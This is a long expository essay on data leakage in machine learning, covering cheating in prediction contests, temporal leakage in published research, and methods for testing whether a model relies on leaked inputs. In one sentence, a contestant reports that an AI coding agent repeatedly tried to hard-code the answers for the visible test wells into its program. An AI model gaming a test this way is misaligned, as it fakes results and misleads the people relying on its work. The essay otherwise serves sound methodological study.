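In 2010, INFORMS asked entrants to predict whether a stock's price would rise or fall over the next 60 minutes. The data had 609 variables, most recorded every five minutes, according to KDnuggets' *Predicting stock price movements (over 60 minutes)* (2010). An entrant predicting the price movement from 9:30 to 10:30 could look at later rows in the table, which a trader at 9:30 would not have. IEOR Tools' *INFORMS Data Mining Competition leaders used Open Source software* (2010), a blog post by an entrant, reports that most of the top finishers used future information to work out the time lag in the price movements.

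It is unclear how much this raised their scores. Mathbabe's notes mention an unnamed stock-market contest whose winner had an AUROC of 0.999. Perlich said in *Predictive Models on Random Data*, an episode of the podcast Data Skeptic, that an AUROC above 0.55 on such a task means something is wrong.

The organisers published two rankings, one for all entries and one for those that had not used future information. No team was in the top three of both. Separate rankings let the organisers reward honest forecasting without disqualifying anyone, but this works only if they can tell which entries used future information.

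Row order can reveal the answer even in tasks that do not involve time. In June 2026, two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, launched a contest on the platform Zindi to identify fish ponds. A day later, an entrant warned in *Critical Data Leakage* (BigZ, 2026) that the training file listed 570 cases without a pond, followed by 393 with one. BigZ suspected that the organisers had sorted the whole dataset by the answer before splitting it, which would mean the test file was sorted too.

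To check this without the test answers, BigZ measured each input's correlation with the answer in the training file and with the row number in the test file. If the test rows were sorted by answer, the row number would roughly track the answer, and the two lists of correlations would be similar. The correlation between the lists was 0.911. According to BigZ, an entrant could get a perfect score by giving each row a higher probability than the one before and switching the yes-or-no answer at row 515.

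The leaderboard already showed a perfect score. Another entrant reproduced the finding and asked the organisers to shuffle the test rows and rescore existing entries. The organisers had not replied in the discussion by 17 June. One commenter expected anyone who used the leak to be caught when the winners had to share their code.

Replacing the data does not always solve the problem. In a forum post, *95% Accuracy notebooks in the recent DRW Crypto Market Prediction Kaggle Comptetition*, an entrant reported that the host of a cryptocurrency contest invalidated every submission after some form of malpractice and released a new dataset, but that very high scores then returned. The entrant suspected that people were using future prices again but did not establish this.

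### Answers from outside the data

An entrant can also find the answers outside the competition's data. The 2011 Social Network Challenge, which Kaggle ran for the IJCNN neural-network conference, used 7.2 million links between 1.1 million users of a social network. The organisers replaced the users' names with random numbers. The test set contained 8,960 pairs of users, and entrants had to predict which half were linked.

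Contestants learned on the forum during the contest that the data came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011), in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, describe collecting Flickr's public links and matching them to the contest's anonymous network. They began with the most popular users, who were mostly the same people in both datasets, and measured how much each pair's followers overlapped. Removing the names barely changed these overlaps, so the team could match ten users by eye. A program then used those ten to identify others. If an anonymous user was linked to several people already identified, the program looked for the Flickr user with the most similar links to those people.

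The program identified both users in 64.7% of the test pairs, with 95.2% accuracy, so the team could look up whether those users were linked. They predicted the remaining pairs with an ordinary model, trained partly on the answers they had recovered. Their final AUROC was 0.981. The ordinary model alone scored 0.953 on the full test set, even with the help of some recovered answers, so the leak probably raised the team's score by at least 0.028. The runner-up scored 0.969 without the leak, and the winning margin of 0.012 could easily have been mistaken for better modelling.

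Once they had a clear lead, Narayanan and colleagues told the organisers what they were doing and offered to withdraw. The organisers accepted the method and remarked on its novelty. The team said they had entered to draw attention to the risk, and warned that checking winners' code might not expose an entrant who hid the method. A cheat could recover the test answers, train an elaborate model on them and submit only the model. Reviewers would find no sign of a lookup in the code, because the stolen answers would be spread over a huge number of learned values.

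Entrants can also work out answers from their scores. Jacob Whitehill, a researcher at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, reached fourth place out of 848 in the first stage of a Kaggle cancer-screening contest without downloading the training data. The contest used log loss, which penalises an entry according to how little probability it gave to each correct answer. Suppose a simpler contest has 100 yes-or-no cases. An entrant who gives every case a probability of 0.5 scores 0.693. If the entrant changes one case to 0.9, the score becomes 0.687 if the answer is yes and 0.709 if it is no, so the entrant learns the answer to that case. Whitehill's method repeats this in small batches, recovering several answers at a time.

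Organisers can prevent some of these attacks by running entrants' programs on test cases that entrants never see. A contestant on bubbles.town describes using AI coding agents in a Kaggle contest to predict rock layers in oil and gas wells. One agent repeatedly tried to write answers for the three visible test wells into the program, which would not have helped because Kaggle replaced those wells with a hidden test set.

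### The PetFinder.my contest

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet-adoption site, ran a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly pets would be adopted from their online profiles. It hoped to use the winning programs to help shelters write better profiles. About 2,000 teams entered, and in April 2019 PetFinder.my (2019) congratulated the "well-deserved winners". The first-place team, BestPetting, received $10,000.

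Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian high-school student who had come sixth, volunteered to help deploy the winning programs on the site. Nine months after the contest ended, he found that BestPetting's program contained answers to the test cases. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team had probably collected them from Kaggle or from PetFinder.my's site. The team had encoded the answers and hidden the decoding step in layers of functions with dull names such as "get_dict" and "process". The program replaced its prediction with a stolen answer for only one pet in ten, so that the score would look realistic.

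Minixhofer calculated that the entry would have scored about 0.428 without the stolen answers and finished around 100th. Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If the score were a simple average over pets, correct answers for one pet in ten would close only about a tenth of the gap to a perfect score, raising 0.428 to about 0.485. Either the program used many more answers in the test that produced the 0.912, or the two scores come from different tests. Either way, Minixhofer's calculation indicates that the team needed the stolen answers to finish first.

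The leaderboard score had been public for months, and the team had not disclosed the answers in its code. DataRobot's *The Problem with Accuracy* says that nobody found a problem with the entry until PetFinder.my tried to use it. To make the program work on a real website, someone with access to the code had to read it closely and understand what each part did, and code that supplied answers for particular old listings had no use there. Minixhofer then tested how much the program relied on those answers by calculating its score without them.

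PetFinder.my disqualified the team. Kaggle permanently banned the member it considered most responsible, who also lost his job at a software company. He apologised, promised to return the prize money and said he had wanted Kaggle ranking points more than the cash. Minixhofer called for winners to publish their code. The rules required an open-source licence, but a team could meet that requirement without making the code public.

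### Whether using a leak is wrong

On Data Skeptic, Perlich argued that entrants may use anything they can find in a contest's dataset, although she acknowledged that some competitors probably saw her team's use of patient IDs as cheating. She also argued that using the IDs was the only way to prove that the data were seriously flawed and that nobody should use the resulting models in practice. A ban on using leaks would be hard to apply fairly, because it would mainly penalise the people who noticed them. In both of the 2008 contests, ordinary models could pick up the leak without their developers knowing.

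The argument against exploiting leaks is that contests exist to find good methods, and a leak lets entrants win by other means. Perlich said she would have built a different model if Siemens had intended to use it, so even the winner did not regard her entry as the best answer to the sponsor's problem. A team with a better way of reading mammograms could have lost to one that had noticed the ID numbers. Perlich was less comfortable with the Flickr entry and said that identifying anonymous users was closer to cheating.

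Her argument that she had to use the leak to prove it existed is weak. BigZ demonstrated a leak from correlations in the files and reported it on the second day of the contest, when the organisers still had time to fix it. Still, an entrant who reports a leak gives up a possible advantage and may get no reply. It seems reasonable to let entrants use a leak that the rules allow if they disclose it before the organisers award prizes. The organisers can then rank those entries separately, as INFORMS did in 2010, and the sponsor knows not to trust the scores. Because BestPetting concealed its leak, PetFinder.my did not know this and tried to build a service on a program that was much worse than its score suggested.

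The definition of leakage is not enough to judge whether entrants behaved badly. The Flickr team and BestPetting both looked up the target itself, which Kaufman and colleagues do not count as legitimate information for any goal. Yet one competition's organisers accepted the Flickr team's entry, and the other's disqualified BestPetting. Because both teams used leaked information, neither score measured the ability to predict. Judging the entrants also requires knowing what the rules allowed and what each team disclosed.

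Organisers also cannot apply the definition by listing forbidden columns. Rosset and colleagues argue that even the patient ID might have been legitimate in other circumstances. If the ID ranges had corresponded to regions with different cancer rates, a model for use in those regions could properly have taken the region into account, but if patients had certain IDs because they already had cancer, the same correlation would be off limits. Such information is also off limits when a model infers it from the shade of an image rather than reading it from the ID column.

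## Temporal leakage in predictive models

Some entrants in the 2010 stock contest deliberately used prices from after the moment they had to predict. Researchers often do this by accident, because they work with datasets that already include later events.

Temporal leakage occurs when a model has access to information from after the time of the decision. To rule it out, a tester has to check, for every test case, that all inputs and all training data, including its outcomes, were recorded before the decision. This requirement also applies to the text a language model was trained on, which makes language models hard to test on past events.

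### One timeline, three leaks

Suppose an online shop wants to stop fraudulent orders before it ships them. It learns of a fraud when the cardholder disputes the charge, and it treats an order as genuine after two months without a dispute.

| Order | Placed | Address | Outcome | Shop learned the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 January | Mill Lane | Genuine | 10 March |
| 2 | 20 March | Dock Street | Fraud | 25 April |
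| 3 | 1 April | Dock Street | Fraud | 6 May |
| 4 | 8 April | Dock Street | Fraud | 12 May |

The shop tests a model on order 3, so the decision time is 1 April. A random split ignores dates and may put order 4 in the training data. If it does, the model learns that Dock Street is suspicious from an order placed after 1 April.

Splitting the orders by date solves that problem, but later information can still leak through inputs calculated before the split. Suppose the developers counted the orders to each address across the whole file, then split it and used the count as an input. For order 3 the input is 3, but on 1 April the shop would have counted only 2. *bioLeak* warns that any preparation step that uses later records can leak in this way.

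The outcome of order 2 is a third leak. Order 2 came before order 3, so a split by date puts it in the training data, labeled as fraud. But the cardholder did not dispute the charge until 25 April, so that label would not have been available to a model trained on 1 April. The shop can fix this by leaving a gap and training only on orders from before 1 February, all of which had a known outcome by 1 April.

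*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data for detecting attacks on industrial control systems, lists other leaks that splitting the data by date does not prevent. For example, an input that summarises several consecutive readings can combine readings from both the training and test data, and developers may use the test data to choose the alarm threshold.

### Leakage in published research

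Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers in which researchers had looked for errors in their own field's use of machine learning. All 22 reported leakage. The 2023 journal version counts 294 affected papers across 17 fields, down from 329 papers in the 2022 preprint. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the total a lower bound because different fields use different names for the same errors and most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

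These totals cover every kind of leakage, and only a small part of them is explicitly about time. In the longer list that Princeton University published in 2024, four of the 41 entries mention temporal leakage. Those four cover software engineering, IT operations, law and political science. In software engineering, reviewers found temporal leakage in 11 of 58 papers. The true share may be higher, because a reviewer can spot a missing test set by reading a paper but usually needs the data to find out when a value became known.

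The political science entry is Kapoor and Narayanan's own study of civil war prediction. From 124 papers, they examined the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared complete code and data. They found leaks in four of the 12, the same four that claimed complex models were much better than logistic regression. These papers were by David Muchlinski's team, Colaresi and Mahmood, Yu Wang, and Aaron Kaufman's team (not the Kaufman who co-wrote the definition of leakage). The complex models were mostly random forests and AdaBoost, which both combine many simple decision rules.

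| Paper | Leak | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski's team | Filled in missing values using training and test data together | Random forests no better than logistic regression |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Reused a dataset with values filled in this way | Random forests no better than logistic regression |
| Wang | Reused such a dataset; ignored dates when splitting it | AdaBoost's lead in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01 |
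| Aaron Kaufman's team | Used inputs that stood in for the outcome; ignored dates when splitting the data | AdaBoost no longer ahead |

In the last case, no model did better than predicting that each country's situation would not change from the year before. Filling in missing values mattered a great deal in Muchlinski's paper because 95% of the test data was missing.

Both papers with temporal leakage also had another leak, and the published comparison corrects all the leaks at once, so it does not show how much of the inflation came from ignoring dates. It does show that a leak can make a complex model look better than a simple one. The leaks affected logistic regression too, but flexible models gained more from them because they pick up accidental patterns more easily.

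The remaining lead of 0.01 means little because civil wars are rare. Another of the 12 papers had only 11 outbreaks in its test data, and its model's AUROC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

### Malware detection

Malware research has far more cases, and most of them have dates. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested published detectors, including DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Researchers in this field usually report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1, and published scores had reached 0.99.

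Pendlebury and colleagues set three constraints for a realistic test:

- All training apps must be older than all test apps.
- The malicious and harmless apps must come from the same period. Otherwise a detector can tell them apart by which version of Android's functions they use.
- The test data must contain a realistic share of malware. MaMaDroid's 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious.

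They then varied the dates while keeping the share of malware at 10%.

| Training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| The same, with retraining every month | 0.82 | 0.68 |

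A random split makes the test easier because malware comes in families of near-copies, and the split puts at least one member of almost every family in the training data. In real use, a detector keeps encountering new families. The constraints also changed the ranking of the detectors. MaMaDroid had the highest published score, but a third detector, a neural network, did best over the two test years, scoring 0.64.

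The constraints leave one gap because they apply to the dates of the apps but not to the dates of the labels. The labels came from antivirus programs, whose verdicts on a new app can take about a year to settle. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset at 2016 partly so that the verdicts would be reliable. But a detector trained on apps from late 2014 may have learned from verdicts that antivirus companies reached during 2015, which did not yet exist when the apps appeared.

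Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the TESSERACT* that obeying the constraints is not enough to make scores comparable. They compared two datasets that both obey the constraints and cover 2014 to 2018. When they trained DREBIN on one year and tested it on the next, its score averaged 0.88 on one dataset and 0.72 on the other.

Part of the problem is that the two datasets dated apps differently. One used the day someone first submitted the app to VirusTotal, a scanning service. The other used a date stored in the app's code, and attackers can change that date. Pendlebury and colleagues had also used the date in the code, and it matched VirusTotal's in the 25,000 apps they checked.

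Old malware also resurfaces. Chow and colleagues rebuilt one dataset twice from the same archive, as it stood in 2019 and as it stood in 2025. In the 2025 version, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already in the training data. Researchers who assemble a "2017" test set years later may therefore get an easier test, even if they follow every rule about the order of the records.

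The choice of training year also affects results. On one dataset, the detector MalScan scored between 0.42 and 0.83 across training years, lower than DREBIN in three years and higher in the fourth. Chow and colleagues recommend averaging results over several splits.

### X-ray labels from the wrong admission

Sorting records by date helps prevent temporal leakage only if each record's labels belong to its date. In *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) audited a dataset of 29,083 chest radiographs from 10,479 patients, with one radiograph per hospital admission. Each radiograph came with 11 other items, such as age and blood counts, and labels for eight diagnoses.

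The labels and the other items never varied between a patient's radiographs, even when the admissions were years apart, which was suspicious because pneumonia and fractures heal. The researchers retrieved the codes from all 75,339 of these patients' admissions and looked for a rule that would reproduce the labels. Of the 10,479 patients, searching the codes of each patient's first record for the name of the disease reproduced the labels for 6,488, and searching all of a patient's admissions together reproduced them for 6,664. Searching only the last record in the file reproduced them for 10,477. The file was not in date order, so the last record could come from any point in a patient's history.

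Tracing each label to its source and comparing its date with the radiograph's showed that only 36.0% of the radiographs had labels from their own admission. Another 31.9% had labels from an earlier admission and 32.0% from a later one. A third of the radiographs labeled as pneumonia came from admissions with no pneumonia code. The patient's age in the dataset almost always matched the admission that supplied the labels, so the blood counts and other measurements probably came from that admission too. If so, a model often received measurements taken months or years after the radiograph.

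Tracing the labels also showed that only 11.1% of the patients labeled as having tuberculosis had been diagnosed with it. The others had codes for things like a reaction to a skin test or a past infection.

Bui and colleagues measured the effect with the F2 score, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. With a random split, models that used only the 11 items scored 0.791. A lookup table that found a training radiograph with the same 11 values and copied its labels scored 0.788, so the models were probably doing little more than recognising patients. When the researchers gave each radiograph the labels of its own admission and kept the same split, the models' score fell to 0.421. When they also kept each patient's radiographs on one side of the split, it fell to 0.294, about the same as calling every case positive (0.291).

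Some of the inflation came from labels copied from earlier admissions, which help a model recognise a patient as much as labels from later admissions do. The 32.0% therefore measures how many labels had the wrong date, not how much those labels raised the score.

Splitting by the recorded dates would not have exposed the problem. To protect privacy, the database shifts each patient's dates by a different amount, so sorting patients by date puts them in nearly random order. The shift preserves the order of events within each patient's record, which is why tracing the labels worked.

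Getting the dates right also uncovered useful information that the original dataset lacked. A rule that predicted a diagnosis whenever it had appeared in an earlier admission scored 0.385, better than any model that used the original inputs.

### Leakage or a changing world

A model can score lower on a split by date than on a random split even if the random split did not leak. The cause may be distribution shift over time, often called drift, which would make any model trained on 2014 data do badly on 2016 data.

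The objection is partly right, but it treats leakage and drift as competing explanations when they usually work together. If malware never changed, a detector would learn no more from 2016 apps than from the same number of 2014 apps. Drift makes later records valuable, and a random split lets the model train on them. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) argues on these grounds that overlapping training and test periods make the task unrealistically easy. Someone who wants to know how a model will do next year should use the lower score, whatever the cause.

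Retraining can help a model that has gone out of date, but it cannot restore accuracy that existed only because of a leak. In the malware study, monthly retraining recovered about 70% of the fall in performance for both DREBIN and MaMaDroid. Since the retrained detectors saw only apps older than the ones they were tested on, most of the fall seems to reflect detectors going out of date. The 70% figure is optimistic, because it assumes that correct labels for all new apps arrive every month. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that detectors may remain inconsistent over time even with retraining.

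Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, tried to separate leakage from drift by splitting their data in several ways. Their detector labels half-second windows of data from an electricity grid, and neighbouring windows are nearly identical. It scored 0.96 when they shuffled the windows and 0.93 when they kept each block of neighbouring windows on one side of the split. Training only on earlier windows gave an average of 0.88 over eight splits, and testing on the last quarter of the data gave 0.80. They attribute the first drop of 0.03 to leakage and the larger remaining drop to drift.

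That division understates leakage. Keeping blocks together removes the near-copies, but the detector still trains on blocks from after the test period, which the definition forbids. The 0.03 is also smaller than the variation between test blocks, about 0.06.

Splitting data by date often leaves less of it for training, which alone can lower a score. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, controlled for this by comparing each test in date order with a shuffled test that used training sets of the same size. Across 14 datasets with real timestamps, the shuffled tests had an AUROC 0.023 higher on average, but they scored higher in only 57% of the datasets. Across 92 datasets of currency prices, where Roth expected no difference, the shuffled tests averaged 0.006 lower.

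*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks on advertisements, found a similar dependence on training-set size. In one period, a random split raised the AUROC by about 0.014 compared with testing on the nearest day. In another period, where the training sets were almost equal in size, this increase disappeared, but it returned when the test days were further ahead.

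A better test would train two models on equal numbers of records, one using only earlier records and the other including some later ones, and score both on the same test cases. Both models would then be subject to the same changes in the world, so a difference in their scores would show what the later records contributed.

Leaks through inputs and labels are easier to separate from drift, because a tester can correct them without moving any record. The shop could recalculate its count of orders as of each order's date and score the model again on the same orders. Bui and colleagues did the same with labels, replacing the copied ones and keeping the split. The radiographs stayed the same, so drift cannot explain the fall in the score. The new task was not much harder to begin with either, since calling every case positive scored 0.282 with the old labels and 0.291 with the new ones.

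## Testing whether a model relies on a leaked input

The researchers who audited the chest X-ray dataset corrected the labels, trained new models and compared the scores. That comparison measures how much the scores were inflated, but it does not show whether a finished model uses a particular input, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the output of a model they already have.

### Presence, reliance and inflation

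Let f be a model, x the legitimate inputs for one case, and z the off-limits inputs. The model relies on z in that case if f(x, z) differs from f(x, z′), where z′ is a blank or another value that z could have had. A model may rely on an input only for some people, for instance if it uses the list of medicines only when a patient is over 50. A test on a handful of cases can therefore miss this reliance.

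Comparing the model's outputs with and without an input works for leaked information that reaches the model through that input. If the leak happened during training, the information is in the model's learned parameters, and blanking an input does not remove it. The test then has to compare the model with the one that the same training procedure would have produced without the leak.

In the thyroid clinic, the program without the medicines column gave the two ill patients scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and its highest score for a healthy patient was 0.7. Suppose the developers restore the column but the program gives it a weight of zero. The leak is present, but the outputs are the same as before, so the program does not rely on it. Now suppose the program adds 0.05 to the score of anyone who takes levothyroxine. The ill patients' scores become 0.95 and 0.65, so the program now relies on the column.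 The leak does not inflate the AUROC, which is still 5/6 because 0.65 is below 0.7, but it does improve the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.149.

Roth measured how much various leaks inflate scores by running a correct and a leaky version of the same analysis on up to 2,047 datasets. Letting the test data influence routine preparation, such as rescaling the inputs, changed the AUROC by about 0.005 or less. Choosing among several models by their test scores raised it by 0.040 on average, with an increase in 92% of the datasets. Choosing models this way inflates the score without using a forbidden input, so a tester who examines only the inputs will miss the leak.

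### Scores that are too good for the task

The easiest check is to compare a model's score with what is known about the difficulty of the task. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a paper that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy, although earlier studies had found that success is hard to predict. Leakage produced the high score, because the researchers had tested the model on data identical or very similar to its training data.

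A surprising score is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove there is a leak. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, warns that a high score can be credible. Looking for surprising scores also misses leaks that produce ordinary ones. In simulations for *bioLeak*, models without a leak had an average AUROC of 0.75. Adding an input that gave each person's average outcome raised the average by 0.089, to about 0.84, which few reviewers would question.

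The check would be more useful if researchers knew how predictable an outcome can be. Kapoor and Narayanan call for research on the limits of prediction, so that reviewers could be more sceptical of results that exceed them.

### A model built on one input

A tester can also look for inputs that predict the target almost on their own. The documentation page *Data leakage and shift detection in Driverless AI* describes how Driverless AI, a program that builds models automatically, does this. The program ranks the inputs by importance, builds a simple model on each important one, and reports an input as a possible leak if its model has a high AUROC.

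A high score shows that the input is closely tied to the target, but not that the input is off limits, since a good diagnostic test should also score well. It also does not show that the full model uses the input.

Weak leaks can stay below the threshold. *bioLeak* includes a similar scan that flags inputs with an AUROC of at least 0.95 (or at most 0.05, which is just as informative). In simulations with no real signal to learn, it flagged one of four planted leaks, a lightly disguised copy of the outcome. One of the other three carried no information in that set-up, so the scan missed two informative leaks.

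The package's case study used gene activity in 2,015 ovarian cancer samples to predict whether patients survived three years. The scan did not flag one planted input, which was the outcome with a lot of random noise added and had an AUROC of 0.77. A joint test, which checks whether all the inputs together predict the outcome better than chance, gave a p-value of 0.01 with the leaks and 0.27 without them. But the joint test also gives a positive result when legitimate inputs predict well. In simulations with a real signal, it flagged the data without leaks every time.

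Single-input models also miss leaks that appear only when inputs are combined. A patient's admission date and the date of the last entry in their record may each be only weakly related to how ill the patient was, but the difference between the two dates gives the length of stay.

### Removing an input and retraining

Developers often delete a suspicious input, retrain the model and compare the scores. If the score drops, the input contributed something that the other inputs could not replace. The drop is a reasonable measure of how much the leak inflated the original score, because the new score estimates what a model could achieve without leaked information.

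Comparing a model with a replacement trained without the leaked input does not show how much either model relies on that input, as Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) point out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. The original model may rely heavily on a leak that its replacement can do without. For example, when the winners of the 2008 pneumonia contest removed their input for the leak, the AUROC stayed at 0.88.

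The two models must also differ only in the leak. In the ovarian cancer study, a careful analysis had an AUROC of 0.610 and a deliberately leaky one had 0.810. But the two analyses also split the data differently, and only the careful one was limited to 100 genes at a time. When *bioLeak* changed one thing at a time, the leaked inputs accounted for 0.093 of the 0.200 difference, though that figure depends partly on the order of the changes.

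### Permuting an input

To permute an input, a tester shuffles its column among the test cases, so that each patient gets another patient's value, and runs the same model again. The column keeps its usual range of values but no longer carries information about the target. Since the model does not change, this comes much closer than retraining to the definition of reliance. Fisher and colleagues define a measure they call model reliance:

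model reliance = average error with the input shuffled / average error with the input intact

A ratio of 1 means that shuffling left the error unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubled the error. For a perfect leak, the original error is zero and the ratio is undefined, but the same authors allow the difference between the two errors as an alternative. Both versions measure lost accuracy, so changes that help some cases and hurt others can cancel out. A tester measuring reliance should therefore also count how many outputs changed.

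The main weakness of shuffling is that it creates impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, for whom the model has no relevant training data. To measure the problem, they simulated a target that was a weighted sum of ten inputs, two of them strongly correlated. Random forests and neural networks appeared to rely on those two more than on three others with the same weight. Linear models were not affected.

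*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that an input with no effect on the target can keep a positive importance, however large the test set, if it is correlated with a useful input. Such a result can still be right about reliance, because the model's output did change. But it changed for cases that will never occur, which matters little to someone deciding whether to use the model.

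One remedy is to shuffle only among similar cases, for example by exchanging pregnancy values only between women. Another is to shuffle the column and then retrain, which avoids the impossible cases but again requires comparing two models. Retraining can change the result. In bicycle rental data, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature looked important when they shuffled it without retraining and quite unimportant when they retrained.

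### Two copies of the answer

Suppose the target is yes for half the cases and no for the other half. Two inputs are exact copies of the target, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the model's score is their average.

| Change | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Permute one copy | 0.875 |
| Remove one copy and retrain | 1 |
| Permute both copies together | 0.5 |

After the tester permutes one copy, half the positive cases score 1 and half score 0.5, while half the negative cases score 0.5 and half score 0. In a random pair of one positive and one negative case, the positive case scores higher three quarters of the time and ties in the other quarter. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875.

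A tester who took this drop as the leak's whole contribution would conclude that the model is still very good without it. Retraining without one copy is even more misleading, because the new model uses the other copy and performs just as well. Only permuting both copies together shows that the model cannot predict without the leak. With three copies, permuting one would not lower the AUROC, since every positive case would still score at least 2/3 and every negative case at most 1/3.

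Leaked inputs have to be tested in groups. Hooker and Mentch reach a similar conclusion, and the most reliable check they know for this problem is to remove or permute pairs of inputs together and then retrain the model. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) suggests permuting when the groups are almost unrelated to each other, because it is faster, and retraining when they are correlated.

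Testing every combination of inputs is impractical. The original Epic sepsis model had 50 inputs, which make 1,225 pairs and far more groups of three or four. Grouping inputs by the event that produced them makes more sense. A diagnosis of an underactive thyroid leads to a prescription, a billing code, a follow-up appointment and repeat blood tests, and a tester should remove all of these at once.

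### Shapley attribution

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a model's output for one case among the inputs. It starts from the average output, reveals the inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. These amounts depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over many orders.

In the example with two copies, the average output is 0.5 and a positive case scores 1. Revealing one copy raises the expected output to 0.75, and revealing the other as well raises it to 1, so each copy receives a value of 0.25. With ten copies, each would receive 0.05, and a moderately useful legitimate input could rank above all the copies. Summing the values within a group solves this if the tester knows which inputs belong together.

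Versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in the inputs they have not yet revealed. Suppose the model used only one of the two copies. A version that fills in each hidden input independently gives the unused copy a value of zero. Another version infers the hidden copy from the revealed one and gives each copy 0.25, even though changing the unused copy would never change the output. The first version matches the definition of reliance, but it creates impossible cases, as permutation does.

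SHAP can point a tester to an unexpected input, including a single word in a text. It doesn't show when the word was written or whether the model was allowed to use it.

### An audit of hospital discharge notes

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, used SHAP to find leaks in clinical notes. Their data covered 1,956 planned spine operations at one academic medical centre. They took BioClinicalBERT, a small language model trained on medical text, and trained it further on these notes to predict which patients would go home the day after surgery, as happened in 438 cases.

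The researchers filtered the notes by date, but phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow" remained. SHAP showed that words like "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" were among the strongest contributors to positive predictions. The researchers then replaced a word in the training notes with a placeholder if it had a high SHAP value and was on a prepared list of discharge-related terms. They trained the same kind of model again on the edited notes.

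| Measure | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Share of flagged patients who went home the next day | 61% | 66% |
| Share of next-day discharges flagged | 68% | 57% |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score improved even though the model got slightly worse at ranking patients, which suggests its probabilities became more accurate. Cho and colleagues describe this as better calibration without a consistent improvement in discrimination, the ability to tell the two groups apart.

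The audit shows that filtering notes by date does not remove statements about what staff expect to happen. Together with the SHAP results, it also makes it likely that the original model relied on those statements. It does not measure how much the model relied on them, because the researchers removed the discharge phrases only from the training notes and tested both models on notes that still contained them. A direct test would have given the original model each test note with and without the phrases and compared the outputs.

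The researchers did not train a comparison model with the same number of random words removed, so part of the change in scores could come from removing words of any kind. They acknowledge this, and also that the placeholder may itself become a cue. The differences in AUROC and AUPRC are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them.

The audit could find only words that were on the prepared list. If a note said that a patient's daughter would collect him in the morning, SHAP might have given "collect" a high value, but the procedure would have left it in place.

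It is also unclear how much of the removed language was leakage. A surgeon who writes "likely home tomorrow" on the day of the operation is making a forecast, and the note exists at decision time. Whether the model may use the note depends on who wants the prediction, as with the troponin order. Cho and colleagues say their method does not fully separate invalid cues from legitimate planning.

The date filter may also have introduced a leak. For patients who went home the next day, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they describe excluding notes from the day before discharge onwards, which would leave several days of notes for a patient who stayed a week. Any mention of the third day after surgery would then reveal that the patient had not gone home the next day. Elsewhere, the paper describes the inputs as notes from the day of surgery only. If that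 was true for every patient, the filter did not introduce this leak.

### Telling training data from test data

A different kind of check looks for differences between the training and test sets. The tester combines their records, labels each with the set it came from, and trains a classifier to predict that label. *Data leakage and shift detection in Driverless AI* describes this as a test for distribution shift. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference. A high AUROC means something distinguishes the two sets, such as a change in how staff filled in a form, and the classifier's most important inputs indicate where to look.

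This test does not use the target, so a positive result does not establish leakage. A correct split by date can produce one because the world changed between the two periods. A negative result does not rule out leakage, because both sets may contain the same leak, as they did in the 2008 mammogram contest and in the records that misled the Duke developers. At Duke, comparing the old records with live ones would probably have been more informative, because a newly arrived child has a much shorter record than almost anyone in the old data.

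### Inputs that should be useless

In the mammogram contest, a better check would have been to train a model on only the patient ID. An ID should not predict cancer, but ranking the training patients by ID group alone gives an AUROC above 0.9, based on the cancer rates the winners published. The same check could be run on the row number, the image file size or the number of blank fields.

If the baseline beats guessing using only inputs that should be useless, the way someone assembled the data has left a trace of the target. Finding out whether the full model uses that trace requires a separate check. Sometimes the trace is legitimate information. The baseline test also depends on someone correctly deciding which inputs should be useless. Blank fields, for instance, can be informative because they often show which tests a doctor chose not to order.

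Shuffling the labels makes every input useless for predicting them. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends doing this and then repeating the entire analysis, including data preparation and input selection. The score should fall to about the level of guessing, and if it stays higher, something in the procedure is leaking. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow that helps scientists without programming skills use published models, suggests a shorter version that shuffles only the training labels and retrains the model.

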